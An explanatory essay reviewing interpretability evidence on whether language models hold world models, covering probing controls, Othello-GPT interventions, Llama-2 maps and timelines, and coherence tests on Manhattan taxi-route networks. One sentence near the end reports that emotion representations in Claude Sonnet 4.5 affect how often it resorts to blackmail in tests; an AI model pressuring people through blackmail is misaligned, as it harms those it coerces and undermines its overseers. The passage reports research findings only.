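# Do large language models contain world models? The interpretability evidence and its critics

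## What a world model is and how researchers look for one

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. Researchers disagree about what such a model learns from this training that lets it answer questions, summarise books and write computer programs. It may learn only a very detailed record of which words go together, or it may also learn an internal model of what the words describe, which researchers call a *world model*. A network with a world model would, when processing a story, have a representation somewhere among its numbers of who is in the room and where the key is. The dispute matters for the *text-only path*, the proposal that training on text can lead all the way to general AI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. If prediction alone does not produce usable world models, something other than text has to supply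 them.

To train a language model, software first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The procedure repeats this *next-token prediction* over an enormous amount of text. Researchers have also trained the same type of network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and turns in taxi journeys, because they can check exactly what situation each sequence describes.

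The network turns its input into a prediction through a series of *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and passes a transformed list to the next layer. These numbers are the network's *activations*. Activations change with each input, while the parameters stay fixed after training, so the activations are the place to look for any representation of the situation in a particular text.

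In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known argument that a language model does have a world model. He argued that to predict the next token well, a network has to understand "the underlying reality" that produced it. To compress the regularities in text, he reasoned, a network has to capture whatever produces them, which for human writing is people with thoughts, feelings and ideas. This argument concerns an extremely good predictor, and it leaves open whether any actual network achieves its accuracy this way or by some simpler method. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever still described the training text as the world projected onto text by people, but he also said that the models generalise far worse than people do.

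The simpler alternative to a world model is usually called "surface statistics". *Emergent world representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the Othello network, describes it as a long list of correlations that reflects no causal model of whatever generated the sequence. Such correlations can work very well until circumstances change. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) gives an example from image recognition. Researchers trained a network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, and found that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. In the training photographs, malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them.

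In 2022 specialists were almost evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who publish on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. It analysed 327 responses, from about 5% of eligible researchers. Of these respondents, 51% agreed that a text-only model could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. The figure was 67% for models that also learn from images or other sensory data. Mitchell cites the even split as a sign of how divided the field is, but the survey ran in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and is now dated. It also deliberately left "understand" undefined. It over-represented researchers in the United States, 61% of whom agreed about text-only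 models, compared with 31% in Europe, so a more representative sample might well have leaned towards no.

Neither side can use the training task to settle whether a language model contains a world model. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of argument the Re-description Fallacy. A model does predict tokens and multiply matrices, but these facts don't show what mechanism it uses to make its predictions.

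### What counts as a world model

The idea of a world model predates the field of AI. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. People still disagree on the details, and those who argue about language models use at least three definitions.

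Li and colleagues use the least demanding definition, in which a world model is an understandable model of the process that produces the sequences. In Othello, that process is a game on a board, so a representation of the board would qualify. "Understandable" here means understandable to people. This requirement is as much practical as theoretical, since nobody would know how to look for a representation that no person could understand.

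Mitchell collects several definitions of a world model from the literature and identifies what they share. A world model captures something causal about the world, and it is abstract or compressed, unlike a large set of statistical associations. The agent can use it easily, and it is relevant to the agent's tasks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wants something closer to what software engineers build. *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (June 2025) defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of a set of entities within some slice of the world. His examples include a database of people and their addresses, the board inside a chess program, and an ant's running estimate of its own position, which lets it return directly to its nest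 after wandering. In the database and the chess program, an engineer can point to where the record is stored. Marcus adds in a footnote that others use "world model" to mean any function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. He doubts that such functions will suffice for general AI, though he concedes that perhaps any sort of model would qualify if "state" is read broadly enough.

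A network can have a world model under one of these definitions and lack one under another. Suppose a researcher could recover a chessboard from a network's activations, but the network computed that board using thousands of narrow rules that occasionally lost track of a piece. Li and colleagues could call that a world model. Mitchell would question the lack of compression, and Marcus would question the missing piece. Much of the dispute seems to come from such differences in definition. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) reports heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

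Models of the planets help explain why Mitchell insists on compression. She borrows a ranking of models from Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT. The lowest is a table of stored answers, such as a list of where each planet stood on every past night, which covers only those nights. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not how Mercury and Earth will stand relative to each other tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model whose gears carry the planets around the Sun, can show that. Its small set of gears replaces a table with an entry for every date, including dates that nobody has recorded. But an orrery cannot show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. That requires a simulator with gravity built in.

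"Having a world model" can also mean three separate things, and an experiment may establish one without the others. Suppose a network reads a story in which Anna puts her key in her coat and hangs the coat in the hall. The network may encode the current state, with activations that carry the information that the key is in the hall. It may encode how states change, for instance that a coat's contents move with it. And it may use either of these to produce its output, so that its prediction of where Anna goes to fetch the key depends on the encoded location. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately define a world model by the state alone, which Andreas would call a map, and leave the effects of actions to later work.

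Researchers also don't infer a world model from correct answers alone, so they examine the language model's internals. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that it had a model of the game.

### Probes and their controls

The standard tool is a *probe*, a small separate model trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. To build one for Anna's key, a researcher would run the trained network on thousands of short stories, record the activations at one layer, and label each record with the object's true location. The researcher would then train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone, without changing the network, and test it on stories that were not in its training set.

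Suppose a probe classifies 87.8% of its test examples correctly. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, uses that figure to ask what a probe's accuracy should be compared with. One baseline is to always give the most common answer. A more demanding one is a probe's accuracy on the same network before training, when its parameters are still random. Random layers scramble their input without destroying it, so a probe can extract a fair amount from them. In the Othello case, always guessing "empty" is wrong for 47% of squares, whereas the probes that Li and colleagues trained on an untrained network were wrong for only 25% to 29%. Only the improvement over the probe's accuracy on the untrained network can be attributed to training.

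A probe can also be too powerful. Suppose the activations hold only a compressed copy of the story. A flexible enough probe could learn to decompress the copy and infer the key's location from the story, and the researcher would wrongly credit the network with that inference. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), says this is why the first Othello results did not impress her. The usual remedy is a *linear probe*, which only takes weighted sums of the activations and picks the answer with the highest total. Such a probe can compute very little, so if it succeeds, the activations must already have held the answer in nearly finished form.

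Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the problem. They took the task of reading a word's part of speech from activations and built a *control task* beside it, in which every word in the vocabulary received a random label. A network has no reason to encode random labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. The gap between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

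selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy. A probe on one layer of ELMo, an early language network, was also much more selective than a probe on a random baseline, though about equally accurate. The method suits facts about single words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences, let alone to the state of a story.

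Pimentel and colleagues, whose argument Belinkov reviews, reject the preference for simple probes. They argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. That seems right as information theory, but containing the information isn't enough to make something a world model. The raw text of Anna's story contains the same information, and nobody would call the text a model of the hall.

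Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turn the practice of probing into a definition. Write *w* for a state of the world, α(*w*) for the text that reports it, *f*₁ for the layers up to the point of measurement, and *g* for the probe. Write φ(*w*) for the simplified description that a person would give of the same state, such as "key in the hall". The network contains a world model if, to a good approximation,

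*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

In words, sending the text through the network and applying the probe gives the same answer as looking at the world directly. Both *g* and φ have to be simple, because otherwise the equation is trivial to satisfy.

Two more conditions rule out trivial successes. The world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same answer. This is stricter than it sounds, because even counts of which words occur near each other encode the relation between countries and their capitals in roughly linear form. The world model counts as *emergent* only if no equally simple function of the output gives the answer either. A network whose whole task was to name the key's location would fail this condition, because the task nearly forces the network to encode the location.

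### Interventions

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus could decode the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word in any meaningful sense. Experimental work that Belinkov describes supports this worry. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

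An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information that the probe finds. The researcher runs the network on Anna's story, stops at some layer, changes the activations until the probe's output switches from "hall" to "drawer", and then runs the remaining layers. If the network now predicts that Anna will go to the drawer, the altered activations must have caused the change, because the text is the same. Altering one layer may not be enough, since later layers also use activations that the researcher left alone, and these can restore the original fact. Li and colleagues therefore altered several successive layers.

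Kenneth Li, lead author of the Othello paper, illustrates both methods with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves and starts to call legal moves itself. Finding a grid of birdseed on the windowsill that matches the board corresponds to a successful probe. The intervention corresponds to rearranging the seeds, and it succeeds if the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

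In an early example from language, Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. Holding that neuron at one value made the network write negative text, and holding it at another made it write positive text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg count this as a causal world model of the reviewer's mood, though an incomplete one, since mood alone does not determine the next character. They think it unlikely that anyone will ever find a complete world model inside ChatGPT. They speculate that the most one can hope for in general-purpose systems is "local" models, which apply to only some kinds of input.

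An intervention of this kind provides much of the evidence needed to meet the definition that Li and colleagues use, but much less of what Mitchell's and Marcus's definitions require. A representation can affect the output and still be a sprawling patchwork, which would not meet Mitchell's definition, or decay over a long text, which would not meet Marcus's.

Researchers must also decide what a probe should look for, and the choice is less obvious for ordinary text than for a board game. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey newer tools that reduce this need to choose a target. Sparse autoencoders split activations into many separate features without a target chosen beforehand, and other techniques translate activations into ordinary sentences. They still include probing, but warn that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from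 the presence of information in a network.

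## The case that models trained on sequences build world models

The best-known evidence for world models comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves. The game suits this research because the board is an obvious thing to look for inside the network. The second main piece of evidence comes from models trained on real text. Researchers decoded a rough world map and a timeline from Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. The Othello evidence is much stronger, because the researchers knew the complete state of the board after every move and could edit the network's representation of it.

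### How Othello-GPT learned to play legally

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one straight run of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can change discs that have been on the board since the opening, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

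Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, with one token for each of the 60 squares outside the four in the centre. The network had to predict the next square in the list. Its input did not indicate which squares are neighbours, that there are two players, or that discs change colour.

On games outside the training set, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained instead on roughly 112,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, so the quantity of data seems to have mattered a great deal.

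Memorised games can't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that begins with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, which took out a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on the rest still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. The withheld games were not entirely new, since the four openings are reflections or rotations of one another and different openings can lead to the same board. But the network receives only lists of square names, and no list in its training data began with C5.

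### Finding the board and flipping a disc

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20% at any layer, which was only modestly better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at layer seven, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. If the probe itself had been reconstructing the board from a scrambled list of moves, its error rate on the untrained network should have been lower than 26%. This is good evidence against that explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because training might merely store the moves in a form that is easier to decode.

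The intervention is the most persuasive part of the study. Suppose that Black opens at C5, where letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. The white disc at D5 now lies between two black ones and turns black. It is White's turn, and the middle of the board looks like this:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | | | | |
| **C** | | | black | |
| **D** | | black | black | |
| **E** | | white | black | |
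| **F** | | | | |

White has three legal moves, C4, C6 and E6, each of which traps one black disc against the white disc at E4. If D5 were white, C6 would become illegal and B5, D3 and F5 would become legal. If the network uses its internal board to make predictions, they should change in the same way when a researcher flips D5 to white on that board without changing the input list of moves.

To flip the disc, the researcher runs the network up to layer four, where the probe classifies D5 as black. The researcher then adjusts the activations in small steps until the probe's output matches the edited board:

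*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

*x* is the activations, *p*(*x*) is the probe's output, *B*′ is the board with D5 flipped, *L* is the mismatch between the two, and α is the step size. Unlike ordinary training, this procedure changes the activations and leaves all parameters fixed. Later layers would otherwise restore the original disc, so the researcher repeats the edit at each layer up to the last and then looks at the resulting predictions.

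Li and colleagues did this for 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. The D5 example would belong to the second group, because Black always has four discs after the first move. If the edited board allowed five legal moves, for example, they took the network's five most probable moves and counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. The network averaged 0.12 errors for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Without the intervention, its predictions averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the edited boards. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the edits produced no error.

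The unreachable positions matter most in the dispute with critics who think the network learns only surface statistics. No game in the training data could have contained these boards, so the network cannot have learned which moves usually follow them. Its later layers must compute legal moves from the individual squares, whether by one compact rule or by many narrow ones.

### Why the linear probes failed

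The failure of the linear probes left some room for doubt. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced that failure to the labels, which classed discs as black or white. The network instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Because the players alternate turns, a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next.

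A small example shows why this makes a linear probe for colour fail. Suppose the activations contain just two numbers relevant to D5. The first, *m*, is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second, *t*, is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

| Disc on D5 | To move | *m* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| black | White | −1 | −1 |
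| white | Black | −1 | 1 |
| white | White | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe computes *am* + *bt* + *c* for fixed weights, and outputs "black" if the total is positive and "white" if it is negative. To get both black rows right, it needs *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, which add up to give *c* > 0. The white rows require −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0 and *a* − *b* + *c* < 0, which together give *c* < 0, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can in effect multiply *m* by *t*, which gives the colour, while a linear probe for "mine" needs only *m*.

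With the new labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% under the old ones. Always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game gets 62% right. The new labels also suit the game better, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) makes this point, and it also recovered the board with linear probes.

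This result largely answers the objection that the probe itself computes the board state, because a weighted sum cannot compute which discs a long series of captures has flipped. It also simplifies the intervention. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a single fixed vector, the "mine" or "yours" direction, to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 with no intervention. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors. They also found a linear encoding of which discs the latest move had flipped, and subtracting it for a disc shifted the predictions towards a board on which that disc had not flipped. So the network encodes something about how the board changes as well as its current state.

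Nanda and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, only some of which use its internal representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, they often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete correct board, and near the end their probes became less accurate. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so cruder rules may be enough. But flipping a disc in the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors against a baseline of 1.99.

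### Does the result extend beyond one small network?

Language models with different architectures can learn to play Othello legally. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven language models on the data from Li and colleagues, and all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time when trained on the full set of random games. The study also reports that the models came to represent the game in similar ways, but this evidence is weaker because it comes from versions trained on only 20,000 games, which still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. Networks that have not yet learned the rules may resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the board. Chess provides more direct evidence. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports that linear probes also recover the pieces on a chessboard from a network's activations, and that editing the encoded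 pieces predictably changes the network's moves.

Othello-GPT refutes a strong claim that critics of training on text alone sometimes make, that next-token prediction can produce only surface statistics. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary text is good enough material for learning a world model. All 20 million games followed the same rules without a mistake and listed every event that affected the board, whereas a novel leaves out most of what happens in a room. The closest parallel in ordinary language that Li and colleagues cite is a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, who further trained two language models on artificial stories and tasks. They found that the activations encoded the state of the situation at least weakly.

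*From Tokens to States* (2026) makes a bolder claim, presenting the Othello board and the Llama-2 maps as instances of one consistent pattern. Whether that is fair depends on how good the maps are.

### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) took the idea of a world model literally and tried to extract a map. They compiled six datasets of names, three with locations and three with dates. They ran each name through the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter Llama-2 models and recorded the activations at the name's last token. They then used a linear probe to predict the latitude and longitude, or the date, from those activations.

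The probe was a *ridge regression*, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum while keeping the weights small:

*Ŵ* = arg min‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖² = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*Y*

Each row of *A* holds the activations for one name, the same row of *Y* holds its true coordinates or date, and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise memorise many of its training examples. The researchers chose λ, the strength of that penalty, by testing on names left out of the fit. They measured success on new names by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than predicting the average.

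| Dataset | Names | *R*², Llama-2-7b | *R*², Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

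Probe scores rose with model size. Within a model, they rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly better than linear ones, reaching 0.926 on the world map. Asking for a place's coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, so the model seems to encode the location whenever the name appears.

The evidence from New York is weak. Gurnee and Tegmark took the larger model's improvement on New York as a hint that still larger models might form detailed maps of cities. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested a probe that used only the spelling of the names, and obtained an *R*² of 0.33. The 0.359 from Llama-2-70b is within the margin of error of that baseline, so it is no evidence of a city map. The results for release dates are much stronger. For songs, films and books, the larger model's probe achieved at least 85% of the possible improvement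 over the baseline.

### Does the model know more than the country?

A high score on the world map does not prove that the model contains a map. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves point out that Llama-2 might encode only which country each place is in, as separate yes-or-no features with no geometry. A linear probe could then give the "France" feature a weight equal to France's latitude, and do the same for every other country. It would put every French town in the middle of France and still score very well, but all the geography would come from the probe's weights. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) calculated that a predictor given only each place's country reaches an *R*² of 0.96, which is higher than any of the Llama-2 probes.

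To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the probe's training data and then tested the probe on places in that country. A probe that had only memorised a position for each country would have no position for the withheld one. They measured *proximity error*, the share of all predicted points that are closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70b, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had no examples from the country. The predictions tended to lie in the right direction but at the wrong distance. For historical figures, withholding a whole century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

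Gurnee and Tegmark call the pattern on the maps "weak evidence" that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into latitude and longitude. They concede that broader groupings could produce the same pattern. A "West Africa" feature, for instance, would help a probe place Ghana without any Ghanaian examples. When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, probes on Llama-2-7b did worse than guessing the average location of the missing continent. The test is harsh because a linear probe must extrapolate far beyond its examples, but a true map should make that extrapolation easier.

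Barenholtz also compared Llama-2-7b with *static word vectors*, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. No network processes the name in context, yet probes on these vectors reached an *R*² of about 0.5 to 0.6 for places. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between places that share a name, reached 0.79. Llama-2-7b was still better, at about 0.9 on the same places, with a typical error of 760 kilometres against 2,450. Within a single country, its predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at 0.35, compared with 0.06 for one set of word vectors. So the model contains some geography finer than the country, but not much. The timeline of historical figures is cruder still, since within a century the predicted order of deaths was close to random.

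In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for why word statistics contain a map. They assume that how often two place names or years appear together, relative to how common each is, depends only on how far apart the places or years are. They prove that word vectors learned from such statistics form regular wave-like patterns, from which a linear probe can recover the coordinates. The predicted patterns also match those in large language models.

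A sceptic can take this as proof that the map is merely word association, but a supporter can reply that the associations have this structure because the world does, and that a network compressing them is learning geography. We cannot settle the disagreement by decoding alone, and it seems more useful to find out what the model does with the information.

### Does Llama-2 use its map and timeline?

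Gurnee and Tegmark searched for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes. In Llama-2-7b they found one whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token had to supply the decade. Fixing the neuron's activation at different values could change the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. In a separate test, switching off one of the "space neurons" most worsened predictions such as the word "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna.

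Three works and one neuron are weak evidence compared with thousands of edited Othello boards. Later work has strengthened the case for time. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) relies on a finding by Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui (2024) that Llama-2-7b has a direction for people's birth years that affects what the model writes. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) recovered curved representations of time and space from the same model and used its probe to steer the model's behaviour. Changing the decade of a song is still a much easier test than flipping an Othello disc. A test as demanding as the Othello one would move a city on the model's internal map and check whether the model's answers about the city's neighbours, climate and travel times all changed to match.

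Gurnee and Tegmark claim only that language models possess "basic ingredients of a world model", a more cautious conclusion than in the abstract of their first preprint. They say that representations of space and time are not a dynamic causal model, and that they only conjecture that such a model is built on these representations. In Andreas's ranking, Llama-2 would have a blurry map with no mechanism for showing how the world changes.

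### Newer models

Llama-2 is now old, and follow-up work on maps has mostly used small models. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models on descriptions of how nearby places relate to each other, then decoded the places' coordinates from the activations. This suggests that a network can assemble a layout from purely local statements, which is encouraging for the idea that models can learn about the world from text alone.

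In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three recent models with roughly 9 to 20 billion parameters (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) to describe locations in Los Angeles or London from their coordinates, and judged the descriptions against Airbnb listings. Before any extra training, two of the models did worse than a program that picked a description at random, and the third did only slightly better. After extra training on the listings, the models' activations showed signs of spatial organisation. The models also described neighbourhoods missing from the training data better when they received each location as a continuous signal instead of as digits in text. This is mixed evidence that models can learn a world model from text alone, because they needed extra training to describe the cities and a non-text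 input helped them to generalise.

The best evidence from a newer and more capable model concerns emotions. Barenholtz describes work by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found that activations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict which emotion a character in a story is feeling, even if the story never names it. They also found that these representations affect the model's behaviour, including how often it resorts to blackmail in tests. Barenholtz repeated the decoding with static word vectors, using similar stories and twelve emotions. The vectors identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, against 8% for random guessing. Vocabulary alone therefore reveals a good deal about a character's mood, but word vectors cannot explain the effects on the model's behaviour.

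## The case that these internal models are incoherent

Besides probing and intervening on a network's internals, researchers can check whether its output over long sequences fits any single world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests of this kind in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* and applied them to networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks nearly always chose a legal turn, but the tests suggested that they were very far from having learned the street map. Later work has partly overturned that conclusion for the best of these networks, while other studies have found similar failures in chess, astronomy and chat models.

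### Why legal moves prove little

The tests apply to any world that a *finite automaton* can describe. A finite automaton is a finite list of states, with rules for which symbols can come next in each state and which state each symbol leads to. In the taxi case, a state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination. The symbols are compass directions such as "N" or "SW", plus one that ends the trip and is legal only at the destination. If streets leave the current intersection only to the north and east, the legal directions are "N" and "E". Choosing "N" changes the intersection but not the destination.

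Earlier studies often measured how frequently a network's top prediction was legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the whole automaton if it identifies exactly the right set of legal symbols after every sequence. But a network that is almost always right may have learned nothing about the state. They show this with a game called cumulative Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. Any column that isn't full is a legal move. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random without tracking the board makes legal moves in more than 99% of states.

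Two Connect-4 boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns and differ only when a column fills up on one. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two distinct states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other, though that continuation may be long. Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole continuations. Their *compression* test checks whether a network treats two histories alike if they lead to the same state. For example, two taxis at the same corner with the same destination have the same legal routes ahead, however they got there. Their *distinction* test checks whether the network separates histories that lead to different states.

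A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every symbol in the continuation a probability above a cut-off, normally 1%. To score compression, the researchers take a pair of histories, sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after one, and check whether it also accepts them after the other. The pair passes only if the network accepts all 30. The researchers repeat this for many pairs, and *compression precision* is the share that pass.

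For distinction, take histories *s*₁ and *s*₂ that lead to different states. Let *D* be the set of continuations that are legal after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂, and let *B* contain only those members of *D* that stop at the first symbol where the two states differ. Let *D*ₘ and *B*ₘ be the same sets with "accepted by the network" in place of "legal". Then

recall = |*B* ∩ *D*ₘ| / |*B*|  and  precision = |*B*ₘ ∩ *D*| / |*B*ₘ|

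Recall is the share of real differences that the network picks up, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. The random Connect-4 program has a recall of zero, because it accepts the same moves after every history.

### The taxi study

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They made three training sets, one of the shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides, one of the paths computed after adding random traffic delays, and one of random walks. They trained a network from scratch on each set, using only origins, destinations and directions, and no ordinary text.

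| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal top prediction | Location probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

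The shortest-paths network found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a linear probe could usually decode its location. Both results are signs of a world model by the standards of the Othello work, but the network failed nine in ten compression tests.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. When a route included an impossible turn, the algorithm added a false street, choosing the one that let the route continue for longest. The map for the random-walk network had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether a few random errors could produce such a map, the researchers corrupted correct routes with random wrong directions at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these corrupted routes was much closer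 to the real one.

The detour test had more practical consequences. At each step, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one with some fixed probability. They closed no streets and made sure a route to the destination still existed. With a 1% chance of a detour per step, the shortest-paths network's share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still completed 97% of trips when half of its turns were replaced, and 74% when three-quarters were.

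A fall to 69% is worse than it looks. The test trips for the shortest-paths network averaged about 39 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, only about a third of trips would include any. Nearly a third of trips failed, so a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected trips fail.

The compression test is strict, since one rejected continuation out of 30 fails the pair. If rejections were independent of each other, a network that accepted about 98% of continuations would score 0.50. But strictness explains little of the shortest-paths network's low score of 0.10, because rejections seem to cluster in particular pairs. When the researchers sampled only 10 continuations, that network's score rose to just 0.14, whereas independent rejections would have raised it to about 0.46.

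The cut-off matters more for the random-walk network. With a cut-off of 0.01% instead of 1%, its compression score was 0.79 and its distinction scores were 1.00 and 0.97, which is close to a pass. The shortest-paths network still scored only 0.29 on both distinction measures. Those scores may be partly unfair, because the test counts low-probability turns as rejected, and the network is right to give a low probability to legal turns that no efficient driver would take. This explanation fits the detour failures less well, because the routes themselves were invalid.

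### A good map and a poor sense of position

A driver with a perfect map will also give impossible directions after losing track of the taxi's position. The noise control does not rule this out, because it simulates misprinted directions, not a lost driver. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the activations of the random-walk network and concluded that its errors come mostly from losing track of position.

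They found a direction in the activations for each intersection. At the best layer, they could decode 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Next they tested whether the network encodes the streets. They inserted the direction for one intersection, fed in a legal turn, and recorded which intersection's signal grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Other interventions showed that the network uses its encoded position to choose legal turns and a separate "goal compass" to head towards the destination.

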